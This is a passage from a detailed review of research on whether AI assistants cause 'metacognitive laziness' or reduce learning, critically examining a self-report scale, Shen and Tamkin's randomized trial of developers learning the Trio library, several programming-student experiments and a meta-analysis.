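With six items, an alpha of .95 implies an average correlation of about .76 between items. Students answered the six statements almost as if they were one statement in different words. This consistency doesn't establish what the scale measures.

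Dizon and colleagues compared laziness scores with students' engagement and disaffection in a three-week simulation course. Disaffection means withdrawing from the work, as in "I just act like I'm working". Laziness scores correlated at .46 with disaffected behaviour and .50 with disaffected feelings, but only .01 and .04 with the two forms of engagement. They conclude that handing metacognition to AI is associated with withdrawal in particular, not simply with lower participation.

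The new scale may correlate with disaffection because it was adapted from a work-avoidance questionnaire. Such a scale ought to correlate with disaffection whether or not it measures metacognition. The survey included neither the original work-avoidance scale nor any measure of planning, monitoring or evaluating, so it can't show that the new scale measures something separate from work avoidance. The item about study strategies does mention a metacognitive activity. But "I avoid challenging learning tasks when AI can do them for me" describes a preference for easy work, and a student could agree with it while checking every line the AI writes.

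The correlations are also odd. Engagement and disaffection were almost unrelated, with correlations between −.07 and .01, so students who said they worked as hard as they could were apparently no less likely to say they only pretended to work. The team treats this as evidence that engagement and disaffection are separate. It could also mean that some students tended to agree with whatever they read, which would inflate the correlation between laziness and disaffection and hide a negative one between laziness and engagement.

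A deeper problem with self-reports is that the students who have most completely stopped checking their understanding may be the least able to report it, because noticing that lapse requires the same kind of checking. Records of behaviour avoid this problem. Monash University describes a project to find behavioural signs of metacognitive disengagement, such as never questioning the AI's output. But those records will need to capture what happens inside the chat, which the original experiment did not.

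### Laziness and its neighbours

Even a good measure would need a clear target, and several other things look much like metacognitive laziness from outside.

Over-reliance means accepting or requesting AI help when this harms one's result or goal, so it depends on consequences. Suppose a student submits an assistant's function after it passes her tests on five lists, and it then crashes on an empty list. She relied on the assistant too much, even though she evaluated its work. A student who accepts a correct repair unread is harder to classify unless we know his goal. He did no checking, which suggests metacognitive laziness, but he over-relied on the assistant only if he wanted to learn to debug, rather than just finish the exercise.

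The essay experiment has this problem too. Before revising, students in the ChatGPT group were told to use the instructions and rubric to get a higher score, and going back to ChatGPT repeatedly was a reasonable way to do that.

Whether a student is cheating depends on the rules, not on how much the student thinks. A student who uses a forbidden assistant is cheating even if they dispute every suggestion and rewrite the whole program. In a course that allows coding agents, a student may legitimately hand in untouched code. Logs often don't show whether a student broke the rules. KQED describes an analysis by Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, of 574,740 academic conversations from accounts with university email addresses. When students asked for answers to multiple-choice questions, Anthropic could not tell whether the questions came from a take-home exam or a practice test.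 If it was a practice test, the student might have been skipping the work or checking answers they had already written down.

Low motivation is easier to separate from metacognitive laziness in theory. A beginner who badly wants her program to run might spend three hours pasting error messages into a chat window, trying each fix and pasting in the next error. She is working hard, but she has no plan and never asks why the fixes fail. By Fan and colleagues' definition she is metacognitively lazy, though few people would call her lazy. She might answer the Hong Kong questionnaire truthfully and score low, because she isn't trying to avoid thinking. *Experiential Versus Instructional Approaches for Eliciting Metacognitive Awareness in AI-Assisted Learning* (2026) prefers the term "metacognitive disengagement", which fits her better because it describes what she does without guessing at a motive.

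Metacognitive laziness is hardest to distinguish from sensible delegation. A student who knows that an exercise is about loops, and asks the assistant for the code that draws the chart, has made a good metacognitive decision. Besides calculators, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* gives the example of literacy, which Plato condemned for letting people hand over mental work. But if the student also asks for help with the loop because she wrongly believes she already understands loops, she has monitored her understanding badly. Her request looks the same as one from a student who judged correctly.

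### One session and a lasting habit

Laziness usually means a tendency to behave a certain way across many situations, but Fan and colleagues watched each student use ChatGPT for one hour. Carrigan, in *Generative AI and metacognitive laziness*, objects that a discrete task designed by researchers, with no real stakes for participants, can't support claims about skill atrophy or metacognitive laziness. He still values the concept. He worries that students will lose their tolerance for difficulty itself, which would do more damage than missing the point of any one assignment. He argues that establishing this requires following people over time.

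His objection defeats any claim that ChatGPT turned these students into lazy thinkers, since they might have planned and checked as usual the next morning. It does less damage to the narrower claim that students check less while a chat window is open. If that is reliably true, and the window is open for every exercise in a course, students will miss practice every week even if their disposition never changes. To show that assistants change students' disposition, researchers would have to give one randomly chosen group an assistant for months, then compare how much both groups plan and check without one.

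Some writers make the stronger claim without such a study. Bokovets and Svyrydova, in *Metacognitive Laziness as a Psychological Phenomenon in the Context of Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, define this laziness as a "stable tendency" that results from chronic delegation to AI and reinforces itself. Their paper is a theoretical review with no new data, and it relies partly on the one-hour experiment. The Hong Kong survey can't supply the missing evidence because students answered it only once. As AlphaGalileo notes, AI use might weaken metacognition, or students who already avoid effort might be more inclined to use AI in this way.

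*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times and reports that their confidence in solving problems independently eroded. But only 18 to 20 people rated its sample problems in the first wave, compared with 33 to 36 in the second and 32 in the third. At least 13 people in the second wave had therefore not answered in the first, so some of the change may reflect who took part. The survey also asked whether people would use ChatGPT on a problem, not whether they checked its answers. In the first wave, 10.5% would have used it on a problem that most of them rated simple and 66.7% on one that most rated difficult, which looks more like sensible delegation than laziness.

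## A randomized trial of developers learning a new code library

Fan and colleagues mostly tested their students on material they had read before receiving any help. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) instead tested people on programming ideas they had used minutes earlier. They randomly assigned 52 Python programmers to work with or without an AI assistant, then gave them a quiz to take without AI. The group with the assistant averaged about 50%, and the other group about 65%.

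The research came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which sells its own coding assistants. The assistant in the trial ran on GPT-4o, a model from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI.

### Learning Trio in 35 minutes

Trio is a Python library for asynchronous programming, in which a program gets on with another job whenever the current one has to wait. Participants had to write, among other things, a function that pauses for 2.1 seconds and then prints a greeting. A natural first attempt would be:

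```python
async def delayed_hello():
    trio.sleep(2.1)
    print("Hello World!")
```

This prints the greeting immediately because the programmer left out `await` before `trio.sleep(2.1)`. Python prepares the pause but never carries it out, then warns that a "coroutine" (here, the prepared pause) was never awaited. Someone who works out what the warning means has learned one of the seven ideas the quiz covered.

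Participants had 35 minutes to complete two tasks. In the first, they wrote a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. In the second, they wrote a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. Everyone had web search, starter code and a short explanation of the Trio ideas involved. Half could also chat with the assistant, which had access to their code and could write complete solutions to both tasks.

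The quiz had 14 questions, worth 27 points in total, on concepts, reading code and finding bugs. Shen and Tamkin left out questions that required writing code because they did not want to penalise small syntax errors.

All 52 participants had used Python for more than a year. Twenty-nine had been coding for at least seven years and only four for three years or less, although Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) calls them "mostly junior". None had used Trio, but 38 had used asyncio, another Python library for asynchronous programming. Shen and Tamkin recruited them through a crowd-work platform, paid each a flat $150 and told them to finish as fast as they could. Their instructions also encouraged the AI group to use the assistant. According to Anthropic, participants knew that a quiz would follow.

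### Cheating in the pilots

The researchers ran four pilot studies before the main trial, and the first two failed because people in the no-AI group used AI anyway. In the first pilot, with 39 people, 35% of that group used AI, some by copying the instructions into an AI tool and pasting back the result. The researchers gave stricter warnings in the second, with 107 people, but about 25% still cheated. Some also used AI on the quiz.

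Cheating of this kind tends to hide an effect because it makes the two groups more alike. It is a reason to be cautious about any online experiment that bans AI without checking whether participants comply.

Shen and Tamkin moved to a second platform, where they could check screen recordings, and saw no AI use in the control group or during the quiz. In the third pilot, the recordings showed participants scrolling between quiz questions and using the code in one to answer another, so the researchers split the quiz over several pages.

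In the fourth pilot, with 20 people, the AI group finished much faster (*d* = 1.11) and scored far lower on the quiz (*d* = 1.7). But only 60% of the control group finished both tasks, partly because they got stuck on ordinary Python, such as formatting text. The researchers added hints on this for the main trial. They also assumed the pilot's effect on learning was inflated, and planned the main trial around an effect half as large. They registered the plan and the quiz's marking scheme in advance.

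### Scores, speed and errors

In the main trial, the AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower on the quiz than the control group (*d* = 0.738, *p* = 0.010). If the assistant made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur in about one such trial in a hundred. These figures imply an SD of about 5.6 points and a 95% confidence interval for the loss of roughly 1 to 7 points, or 4% to 27% of the quiz.

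Shen and Tamkin describe the gap as 17%, and most coverage repeats that number, but a gap of 4.15 points out of 27 is 15.4%. Anthropic gives the averages as 50% and 67%, while the chart in the same post shows the controls at about 65%, which fits a 4.15-point gap better. Shen and Tamkin don't explain the discrepancy in the paper. When they posted a revised version in February 2026, they listed only corrections to a table of participants and a link.

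The discrepancy is small compared with the confidence interval. A bigger problem is that readers can easily misunderstand "17%". The headline of InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* says AI assistance reduces "developer skill mastery by 17%", but the researchers measured a gap in percentage points on one quiz. The AI group's score was nearly a quarter lower than the control group's.

The AI group took about 23 minutes on average and the controls about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.391). Everyone in the AI group finished, but four of the 26 controls ran out of time on the second task. Those four had less practice with some of the quiz material, which should, if anything, have lowered the controls' average quiz score.

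The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on code reading. The median AI user encountered one error while coding, compared with three for the median person in the control group. Twelve people finished both tasks without seeing any errors, and only two of them were in the control group. The control group also saw more errors specific to Trio, such as the warning about a missing `await`, and the quiz tested some of the ideas behind those errors.

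As the lost-practice account predicts, the biggest loss was in the skill that people had handed over to the AI. This is weaker evidence than the overall gap, though, because Shen and Tamkin had not planned the comparison in advance and the 14 questions covered three types, with only a handful of each.

### Six ways of using the assistant

The researchers watched the screen recordings, noted each request, error and paste, and sorted the AI users into six patterns. The patterns cover 24 of the 26 AI users, and one of the other two had no recording.

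| Pattern | What people did | People | Average time (minutes) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI delegation | Asked for code and used it as the answer | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Progressive AI reliance | Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Iterative AI debugging | Repeatedly asked the assistant to check or repair their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Generation-then-comprehension | Got code first, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
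| Hybrid code-explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 | 65% |

Twelve people used the first three patterns and twelve used the other three. Weighting each score by the number of people gives:

low-scoring patterns: (4 × 39 + 4 × 35 + 4 × 24) / 12 ≈ 33%

high-scoring patterns: (2 × 86 + 3 × 68 + 7 × 65) / 12 ≈ 69%

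All 24 people average 51%, which agrees with the AI group's reported score. Those in the high-scoring patterns did about as well as the controls, so the whole shortfall appears to come from the twelve who relied on the assistant to write or fix code. This could suggest that an assistant does no harm to people who use it thoughtfully.

That conclusion assumes that the patterns of use caused the differences in quiz scores. The trial can't support this assumption because participants weren't assigned to the patterns. A programmer who already understood asyncio might have needed to ask only one or two conceptual questions, and would have scored well on the quiz without the assistant. One who was lost might have repeatedly asked the assistant to fix their code.

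How much this matters depends on how closely people's choices followed their ability. If the two were unrelated, the twelve people in the high-scoring patterns lost nothing, and the other twelve lost more than 30 percentage points.

Suppose the people who used the high-scoring patterns were exactly those who would have finished in the top half without AI. They should then be compared with the top half of the controls. If scores follow a bell curve with an SD of 5.6 points (21% of the quiz), the top half of the controls would average about 82% and the bottom half about 49%. AI would have lowered scores by about 13 percentage points for people who used the high-scoring patterns and about 16 for the rest, so how they used it would have made hardly any difference.

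Both explanations are probably partly right, but the published averages fit either one. Anthropic accepts that the analysis "does not draw a causal link" between patterns and learning. The paper's abstract is worded less carefully, describing three of the patterns as ones that "preserve learning outcomes".

Within each group, people who spent more time actively coding scored lower on the quiz. Shen and Tamkin explain that experienced programmers needed less time and also knew more to begin with, so they don't conclude that coding harms learning. The same caution should apply to the patterns, which may also reflect differences in ability.

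Ability is a much less likely explanation for the gap between the AI group and the controls, because the assistant was assigned at random. The groups still differed somewhat. Six controls and three AI users had full marks on a short test of asynchronous programming before the trial, while the AI group was slightly quicker on a warm-up exercise that everyone did without AI. Adjusting for warm-up time barely changed the effect (*d* = 0.725), and the *p*-value already accounts for chance differences between randomly assigned groups.

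The results for single patterns are too uncertain to rank. The two people who got code and then asked about it averaged 86%, but with an SD of 21 percentage points, that average has a standard error of about 15 points, so it could have been 60% by chance. Even the average for the seven people who asked only about concepts has a standard error of about 8 points. The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* nonetheless presents getting code and then asking about it as the most successful strategy.

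### Do errors teach?

Shen and Tamkin suspect that the control group learned more because they met more errors and resolved them independently. In *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, the blogger jenniferplusplus doubts this because the people who kept asking the assistant to debug spent the longest on the tasks and must have met plenty of errors, yet scored lowest.

The objection weakens the idea that seeing errors is enough more than the idea that people learn by resolving them. The seven who asked only about concepts also ran into many errors, but they repaired their own code and averaged 65%, compared with 24% for those who handed the repairs over. Those who handed them over may have been weaker programmers to begin with, so this comparison can't settle the matter either. Across the AI group, people who used a larger share of their requests for debugging scored lower (*r* = −0.41),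 while the total number of requests had no clear relationship with the score.

AI users who retyped the assistant's code by hand had similar quiz scores to those who pasted it. Nine pasted, nine retyped and four did some of each. We would expect this from the generation effect, because someone who retypes a line has not had to come up with it.

### What critics dispute

jenniferplusplus rejects the trial's main conclusion altogether. Her argument is that the controls worked under more stress in a bare online editor, without code completion, so the trial really compared tools with no tools. This is a good reason to distrust the comparison of speeds. It explains the quiz result less well, since stress and poor tools ought to have hurt the controls, who scored higher. Part of their advantage might still have come from writing out details that ordinary code completion would have supplied. If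 so, an older tool with no AI chat might also reduce learning somewhat.

Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts that people learn less from a task they delegate, but argues that they may learn more overall if they complete more tasks. In his example, an AI user learns 75% as much from each task, and so would have to do a third more tasks to learn as much overall. AI users in this trial took 23 minutes instead of 25, which would allow only about 9% more tasks. Goedecke replies that the retypers hid a real gain in speed, and that the other AI users were about 25% faster. Even that gain would fall slightly short in his example, and the comparison is no longer randomized once the retypers are excluded.

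He also finds the choice of GPT-4o odd, given that better models existed. This probably matters little for learning, because the assistant could already solve both tasks completely. A newer model would mainly help people who had trouble getting a correct answer from GPT-4o.

sicpers.info's *Opinionated Read* complains that Shen and Tamkin did not name the platform or publish the assistant's full instructions and the whole quiz, which makes the trial hard to repeat. That is a fair complaint. The same post suggests that the least experienced programmers gained speed at no cost to their learning, but there were only four of them in the entire trial, so the data can't support any conclusion about them.

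The writer Tom Smykowski, quoted by InfoQ, argues that the trial concerns learning something new, not programming in general. That makes it more relevant to students, who meet something new every week. But experienced developers learning a library already know how to plan a program and read an error message. Beginners who hand work to an assistant may miss practice in those skills too, or they may get so stuck without help that using one does more good than harm. The trial can't show which is more common.

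Participants were also told to be quick and paid a flat fee, with no reward for a good quiz score, so delegating was a sensible way to do the job. Another developer who reviewed the trial, smbadiwe, notes that participants would never have to maintain the code they wrote, whereas someone at work would. One AI user said they had wanted to understand Trio better but knew there wouldn't be time. Another wrote "I feel like I got lazy" and admitted to reading the introduction less closely than usual.

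Those comments are about the closest thing the trial has to evidence on metacognition. Shen and Tamkin did not measure planning, monitoring or evaluating, and their records are ambiguous. Of the 25 AI users with recordings, 21 asked for at least one explanation and 16 asked for code. Some spent minutes on a single request, rereading the instructions and rewriting the question, and a chat log alone would not show that thinking. The trial is good evidence that access to an assistant lowered scores, but it can't establish that people learned less because they had stopped checking their own understanding.

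After the quiz, the AI users rated their own learning lower than the controls rated theirs, and they seem to have been right that they had learned less. This doesn't rule out an earlier illusion of understanding, because the quiz was difficult and could have corrected a mistaken belief about how much they had learned.

The quiz also came immediately after the tasks, so by Soderstrom and Bjork's definition it measured performance more than learning. Anthropic says the trial does not establish whether such a quiz predicts long-term skill. The AI group might have caught up later or fallen further behind.

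None of the later trials covered here repeats the design exactly, but two trials with students bear on questions it left open. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who had worked without AI scored higher immediately and on a later quiz. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues found that students understood their own code less well after using a coding agent than after using a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets.

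## Experiments with programming students

Shen and Tamkin's participants could already program, so their trial did not show how an assistant affects people still learning to program. Researchers have tested this with children, university students new to Python and first-year computing students. Students usually scored higher while they had the assistant. On later tests without AI, most groups did about as well as students who had never had an assistant, but one group remembered much less of what they had just done.

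### Children learning Python with Codex

Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues (2023), in *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*, taught Python to 69 children aged 10 to 17, none of whom had done text-based programming before. Half could use Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. They typed a description of what they wanted into a box beside the editor, and Codex inserted the code.

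The course lasted three weeks. It began with a session in Scratch, a language in which children snap blocks together, and a test of what the students had learned. Over the next seven sessions, the students worked through 45 Python tasks at their own pace, from printing text to loops and lists. Codex was an old model, but it solved 41 of the 45 tasks from the unchanged task descriptions.

Children with Codex completed 15% more tasks than those without it and scored 80% higher on them, in less time and with fewer errors. On a test without Codex right after the training, the two groups did about equally well. A week later, the Codex group did slightly better on both coding tasks and multiple-choice questions, but chance could easily explain the difference. With about 35 children in each group, the 95% confidence interval is almost half a standard deviation on either side of the result, so the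 experiment could have missed a modest loss or a fairly large gain.

Unlike in ordinary AI use, the children had to modify a program by hand, without Codex, after every task. A child who had generated a loop soon had to work out how to change one. Both groups did about equally well on these modifications, so the Codex group must have understood a good deal of the code. But the exercises gave that group regular practice without AI, which a student with an assistant always open doesn't get. Instructors also marked the children's work and sent feedback. The results are encouraging about AI-written code in a course built this way, but much less informative about teenagers using a chatbot on their own.

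### Solutions or explanations

In *AI Meets the Classroom*, Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024) distinguish using an assistant as a substitute for practice from using it as a complement. Asking for a finished answer to an exercise is substitution, while asking what Python's `str()` function does and then writing the answer alone is complementary use.

Two laboratory experiments took place at a German university in June 2024. Nearly all the participants were new to Python or beginners. Everyone took a test of 20 coding questions, spent exactly 45 minutes on a tutorial with 24 exercises, and took a second test on the same topics. A randomly chosen half could chat with ChatGPT during the tutorial but not during the tests. ChatGPT could solve every question. Participants earned €10 plus €1 for each correct answer on the final test.

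During the first experiment, with 107 people, the researchers noticed that the laboratory's computers were blocking copy and paste. Anyone who wanted ChatGPT to do an exercise had to type the question into the chat and retype its answer. The researchers hadn't intended this, so three weeks later they ran the experiment again with 69 other people and let them copy and paste.

| Group | First test | Exercises solved | Final test | Gain between tests |
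|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasting blocked, no AI | 3.1 | 15.1 | 7.9 | 4.8 |
| Pasting blocked, ChatGPT | 3.6 | 16.3 | 9.0 | 5.4 |
| Pasting allowed, no AI | 2.6 | 14.3 | 6.8 | 4.2 |
| Pasting allowed, ChatGPT | 3.7 | 18.0 | 8.8 | 5.0 |

In both experiments, the ChatGPT group improved about 0.2 SD more than the other group, but neither difference was statistically significant. Rough 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.2 to 0.6 SD in the first experiment and −0.2 to 0.7 SD in the second. A loss as large as the one Shen and Tamkin found is therefore unlikely here, even though these participants knew far less programming and had to write code in the final test.

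People sent ChatGPT 7.7 messages on average when they could paste, compared with 4.5 when they had to type everything. Almost all the extra messages were requests for solutions, while the number of requests for explanations stayed the same. In the second experiment, people sent 42% of their solution requests without having tried the exercise.

Lehmann and colleagues then compared the two ChatGPT groups with each other. After adjusting for differences such as scores on the first test, they found that people who could paste solved 1.73 more exercises. Each additional exercise solved went with 0.67 more correct answers on the final test. But among people who had solved the same number of exercises, those who could paste got 1.41 fewer answers right. The two effects nearly cancel:

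1.73 × 0.67 − 1.41 ≈ −0.25 questions

The researchers interpret this as a trade-off in which students who ask for solutions cover more topics but understand each one less. Students who asked for explanations tended to understand each topic better but did not score higher overall, perhaps because reading explanations takes time.

The calculation probably overstates the loss of understanding because it compares people who completed equal numbers of exercises, and pasting raises that number. If two people each complete 16 exercises but one pasted six of the answers, the one who solved all 16 alone is probably the better programmer and would have scored higher anyway. The safer conclusion is that a pasted exercise teaches less than one the student solves, and that in 45 minutes the extra exercises roughly made up for it. The researchers also did not randomly assign people to the two experiments,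 although the groups without AI performed similarly in both.

The same adjustment matters for their conclusion that AI harms students who start with less knowledge. They split participants at the median score on the first test. In the upper half, people with ChatGPT answered about 2.6 more questions correctly on the final test than people without it. In the lower half, the difference was almost exactly zero. The weaker students appear to do worse with ChatGPT only after the researchers adjust for the number of exercises solved. So the gap between stronger and weaker students widened because the stronger ones gained. Similarly, Kazemitabaar and colleagues found that children with higher Scratch scores did significantly better on the test a week later if they had used Codex.

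People with ChatGPT also overestimated how much they had learned. For the same actual improvement, they rated their learning about a third of a point higher on a five-point scale than people without it did. The theory predicts this illusion of understanding, though the effect was small. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, however, AI users rated their learning lower than the other participants did.

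### When ChatGPT went down

The same researchers had more worrying results from two graduate programming courses at a Dutch university in spring 2023. Because they could not see who used ChatGPT for the weekly assignments, they had it answer every question 50 times and measured how closely each student's code matched the most similar of the 50 answers. Students whose earlier answers looked more like ChatGPT's got lower grades on later questions.

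Struggling students might both copy more and get lower grades, so the researchers used ChatGPT's outages to isolate the effect of copying. Students who were working during an outage had less opportunity to copy, for reasons unrelated to their ability or effort. The researchers estimated that each answer identical to ChatGPT's lowered a student's grades on all later questions by 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1.

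Taken literally, 20 such answers would take away more than a student's whole grade, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. The later questions were also homework that students could do with ChatGPT, and the average grade was 0.95, so the grades don't show how well students could do unassisted. Still, the field study suggests why the laboratory experiments found no loss. Students in the laboratory had to stay for 45 minutes and could use the time they saved on more exercises, whereas students in the courses all had the same assignments and finished early if they copied an answer.

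### Hints, answers or no AI in Munich

*The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026) reports a larger trial at the Technical University of Munich, where a team led by Patrick Bassner gave students in an introductory course one of three kinds of help. Some had ChatGPT, some had Iris, the university's own AI tutor, which gives hints but withholds full solutions, and the rest had ordinary web resources. The students spent 90 minutes on a program that adds up numbers using several threads (parts of a program that run at the same time).

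TUM's *Study Results* reports on 275 students, of whom 88 had ChatGPT, 91 had Iris and 96 had no AI. Average exercise scores were 72% with ChatGPT, 58% with Iris and 30% without AI. Compared with the group without AI, the ChatGPT group scored 1.10 SD higher and the Iris group 0.76 SD higher. All three groups knew more after the session, but they didn't differ significantly in how much they had learned (*p* = 0.311) or in how well they understood code (*p* = 0.136).

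With about 90 students in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two groups extends roughly 0.3 SD on either side. The trial was therefore big enough to detect a loss on these tests like the 0.74 SD that Shen and Tamkin found, but it could have missed a loss of 0.2 SD.

The biggest weakness is that quality filters removed 177 of the 452 participants. The randomly assigned groups remain comparable only if the filters removed similar people from each. If they removed more of the students who gave up in one group than in another, the remaining students would differ for reasons unrelated to AI. The team also didn't test anyone later, so the results can't show whether a difference would have emerged after a few weeks.

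Students with either assistant were much less frustrated than those without one and reported a lighter mental load. They found ChatGPT easier to use than Iris and more helpful with the exercise. The team calls this a "comfort trap", and TUM warns in its summary that the comfort of ready-made solutions hides weaker engagement and less learning. But students with ChatGPT did not learn measurably less in the trial than students with Iris or with no AI.

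Some students did poorly even with ChatGPT. Scores in that group averaged 72 out of 100 with an SD of almost 40 points, which is possible only if around a fifth of the group or more scored below half. In an earlier TUM experiment, 33 students implemented a compression-related algorithm with Iris, ChatGPT or no AI, and again the groups learned about the same amount. Interviews afterwards showed that students under time pressure cared more about finishing than about learning, whichever tool they had. ChatGPT users looked elsewhere for confirmation more often than Iris users did, and chat logs would not record that kind of checking.

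### Remembering the code in Sydney

Among these experiments, only *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* found a clear loss. Researchers at the University of New South Wales recruited 59 undergraduates who were taking, or had recently finished, their first computer science course. The students had 30 minutes to complete three C functions, each harder than the last. One group had ChatGPT, and the other had Google with its AI features turned off.

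| Measure | ChatGPT | Web search | Difference (Hedges' *g*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding score | 89% | 69% | 1.24 in favour of ChatGPT |
| Recall straight afterwards | 41% | 53% | 0.71 in favour of web search |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% | 0.77 in favour of web search |
| Share of the code students felt was theirs | 45% | 81% | 1.05 in favour of web search |
| Average time on the tasks | 16.4 minutes | 24.1 minutes | Not tested |

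These results cover 55 students, 29 with ChatGPT and 26 with web search. The researchers left out three students who never attempted the last task and one who had ChatGPT but didn't use it. One of the three who never attempted the last task had asked ChatGPT to act as a tutor and reply only with questions and hints. The conversation kept returning to the same points, and the student ran out of time on the second task. Leaving out people because of how they used the tool makes the groups slightly less comparable, though four exclusions are unlikely to account for a difference this big.

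The recall test had ten open questions, some about general programming concepts and others about details of the students' submitted solutions. Students answered without seeing their code. For the first question, they had to recall a line of it. Immediately after the session, 85% of the web-search group could do this accurately, compared with 48% of the ChatGPT group. Two days later, 41% of the ChatGPT group could not remember any line, compared with 4% of the web-search group.

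Remembering code is different from being able to program, and working programmers often forget the exact wording of their code. A student who wrote the passing-grades program yesterday may remember typing `if grade >= 70` but be unable to adapt the program to average the failing grades. Another may have forgotten every line but be able to write both programs in a few minutes. The second student is the better programmer, even though the first would do better on a question about her own code.

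The question about a line of code also favours students who typed their code. A student who pasted in ChatGPT's function had never written a line to remember, so failing to recall one mostly confirms that she pasted it. Based on the published counts, that question accounts for nearly a quarter of the gap between the groups on both occasions. The rest comes from the other nine questions, for which the researchers did not report separate totals for concepts and details. If most of it came from concepts, the students with ChatGPT learned less programming, but if it came from details, such as how their function treated an unusual input, they may only have paid less attention to these three exercises. Asking the students to write a fourth function on their own would have measured their skill much more directly.

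The 48-hour quiz is also a limited test of memory, because everyone had answered the same ten questions two days earlier, and answering them is practice at remembering. Both groups scored almost the same as they had the first time, so the students with ChatGPT did not forget faster. Without the first quiz, though, both groups might have forgotten more, and perhaps at different rates.

Students who felt that less than half of the code was theirs may have been right. Of the 29 students with ChatGPT, 15 pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted the answer. The other 14 wrote the code themselves and used ChatGPT to check or debug it. The researchers noticed this split only during the experiment and did not compare the two groups' recall.

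This experiment did collect some evidence about effort. Both groups rated the first task at about 2.9 on a nine-point scale of mental effort. On the two harder tasks, ratings rose by about 2.3 points among students using web search but only about 1.1 among those using ChatGPT, although the groups did not differ significantly in how difficult they found the tasks. Three students using ChatGPT finished the hardest task in under a minute. Pupil size showed no clear difference, and the heart-rate sensors produced usable data for only about a third of the tasks.

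These students reported less effort and remembered less. The Munich students with AI also reported a lighter load, but they learned about as much as the other students there. A lighter load therefore doesn't reliably go with less learning, and neither experiment manipulated effort to test whether reducing it causes people to learn less.

### Ten studies together

In *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026) combined the results of ten studies of programming students, with 1,069 participants in total, giving more weight to the more precise studies. On average, students who learned with AI scored slightly higher on the final test (*g* = 0.14), but the 95% confidence interval (−0.18 to 0.47) includes both a small loss and a moderate gain.

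The average is not very meaningful, because it mixes two kinds of test. In three of the studies, students in the AI group could use AI in the exam. Their scores measure assisted performance. Maier and colleagues analysed the two kinds separately:

| Exam | Studies | Average effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI allowed | 7 | −0.06 | −0.36 to 0.24 |
| AI allowed for the AI group | 3 | 0.76 | 0.24 to 1.28 |

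The relevant figure for whether students learn less is −0.06. It is very close to zero, but the interval includes a loss of about a third of a standard deviation. The figure of 0.76 is what we would expect when some students have help in an exam and others don't. All three of those studies also received one of the two worst ratings for risk of bias.

Results differ between studies even when the exams are similar. Maier and colleagues estimate that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.5. If those effects follow a bell curve around 0.14, about 95% of them lie between −0.8 and 1.1. AI would then do serious harm in some courses and help a great deal in others. Whether the exam allowed AI explained a little under half of this variation. Programming language, course length, student age and type of AI tool explained none of it, though comparisons among only 11 results can easily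 miss a real pattern.

The quality of the evidence is mixed. The text of the meta-analysis describes four of the ten studies as experiments and six as quasi-experiments, in which researchers compare groups they did not form at random, but its list of studies treats six as randomized. The results with a lower risk of bias average −0.04 and those with a higher risk 0.32. Chance could explain this difference, but it hardly strengthens the case for a benefit. Maier and colleagues also excluded 29 reports, on productivity as well as learning, because they lacked the necessary statistics. They asked the researchers behind otherwise suitable studies for the missing numbers, but none supplied them.

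The ten include Kazemitabaar and colleagues' experiment and *Computer Science Education in ChatGPT Era*, which reports a controlled experiment with 182 students in a first-year course. Using ChatGPT for practical assignments made no significant difference to these students' performance (*p* = 0.730).

The search for studies ended on 5 December 2025, so the meta-analysis omits the Munich trial, the Sydney experiment, Shen and Tamkin's trial and Balepur and colleagues' work on coding agents. It also omits the laboratory experiments by Lehmann and colleagues, which had been public since 2024. The Munich trial has about a quarter as many students as the ten pooled studies combined. The missing experiments include clear losses, results near zero and slight gains, so adding them would probably leave the average close to zero and the results as varied as before.

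### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in so many ways that no single difference can explain their results. The main ones are these:

| Participants | Time spent | How they could get a full solution | Test without AI | Result for the AI group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children using Codex | Seven sessions at their own pace | Type a request | Coding and multiple choice, at once and after a week | No clear difference |
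| German students, pasting blocked | 45 minutes for everyone | Type the question and retype the answer | Writing code, at once | No clear difference |
| German students, pasting allowed | 45 minutes for everyone | Paste | Writing code, at once | No clear difference |
| Munich students | A 90-minute session | Ask ChatGPT; Iris withheld it | Knowledge and understanding code, same session | No clear difference |
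| Sydney students | 16 minutes with AI, 24 without | Paste | Recall of concepts and their own code, at once and after 48 hours | Lower by 0.71 and 0.77 SD |
| Developers learning Trio | 23 minutes with AI, 25 without | Paste | Concepts, reading code and debugging, at once | Lower by 0.74 SD |

**Time on task.** Contractor and Reyes distinguish between AI's possible effects on how long students study and on how much they learn in a given time. An experiment that lets students choose how long to work measures both effects together. The Sydney students with ChatGPT spent about a third less time on the tasks, which might fully explain why they remembered less. Per minute on the tasks, they scored slightly more on the first recall test, at 2.5 percentage points compared with 2.2. This comparison is crude because students would have known some of the answers before they started.

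The researchers in Sydney deliberately did not adjust their results for time, because ChatGPT was what shortened the work and the adjustment would have removed part of its effect. Their result is the better guide if students stop working when they finish early, but the comparison at a fixed 45 minutes is better if students use the saved time to do more exercises, as Lehmann and colleagues' participants did. Time can't explain Shen and Tamkin's result, because their two groups worked for almost equally long.

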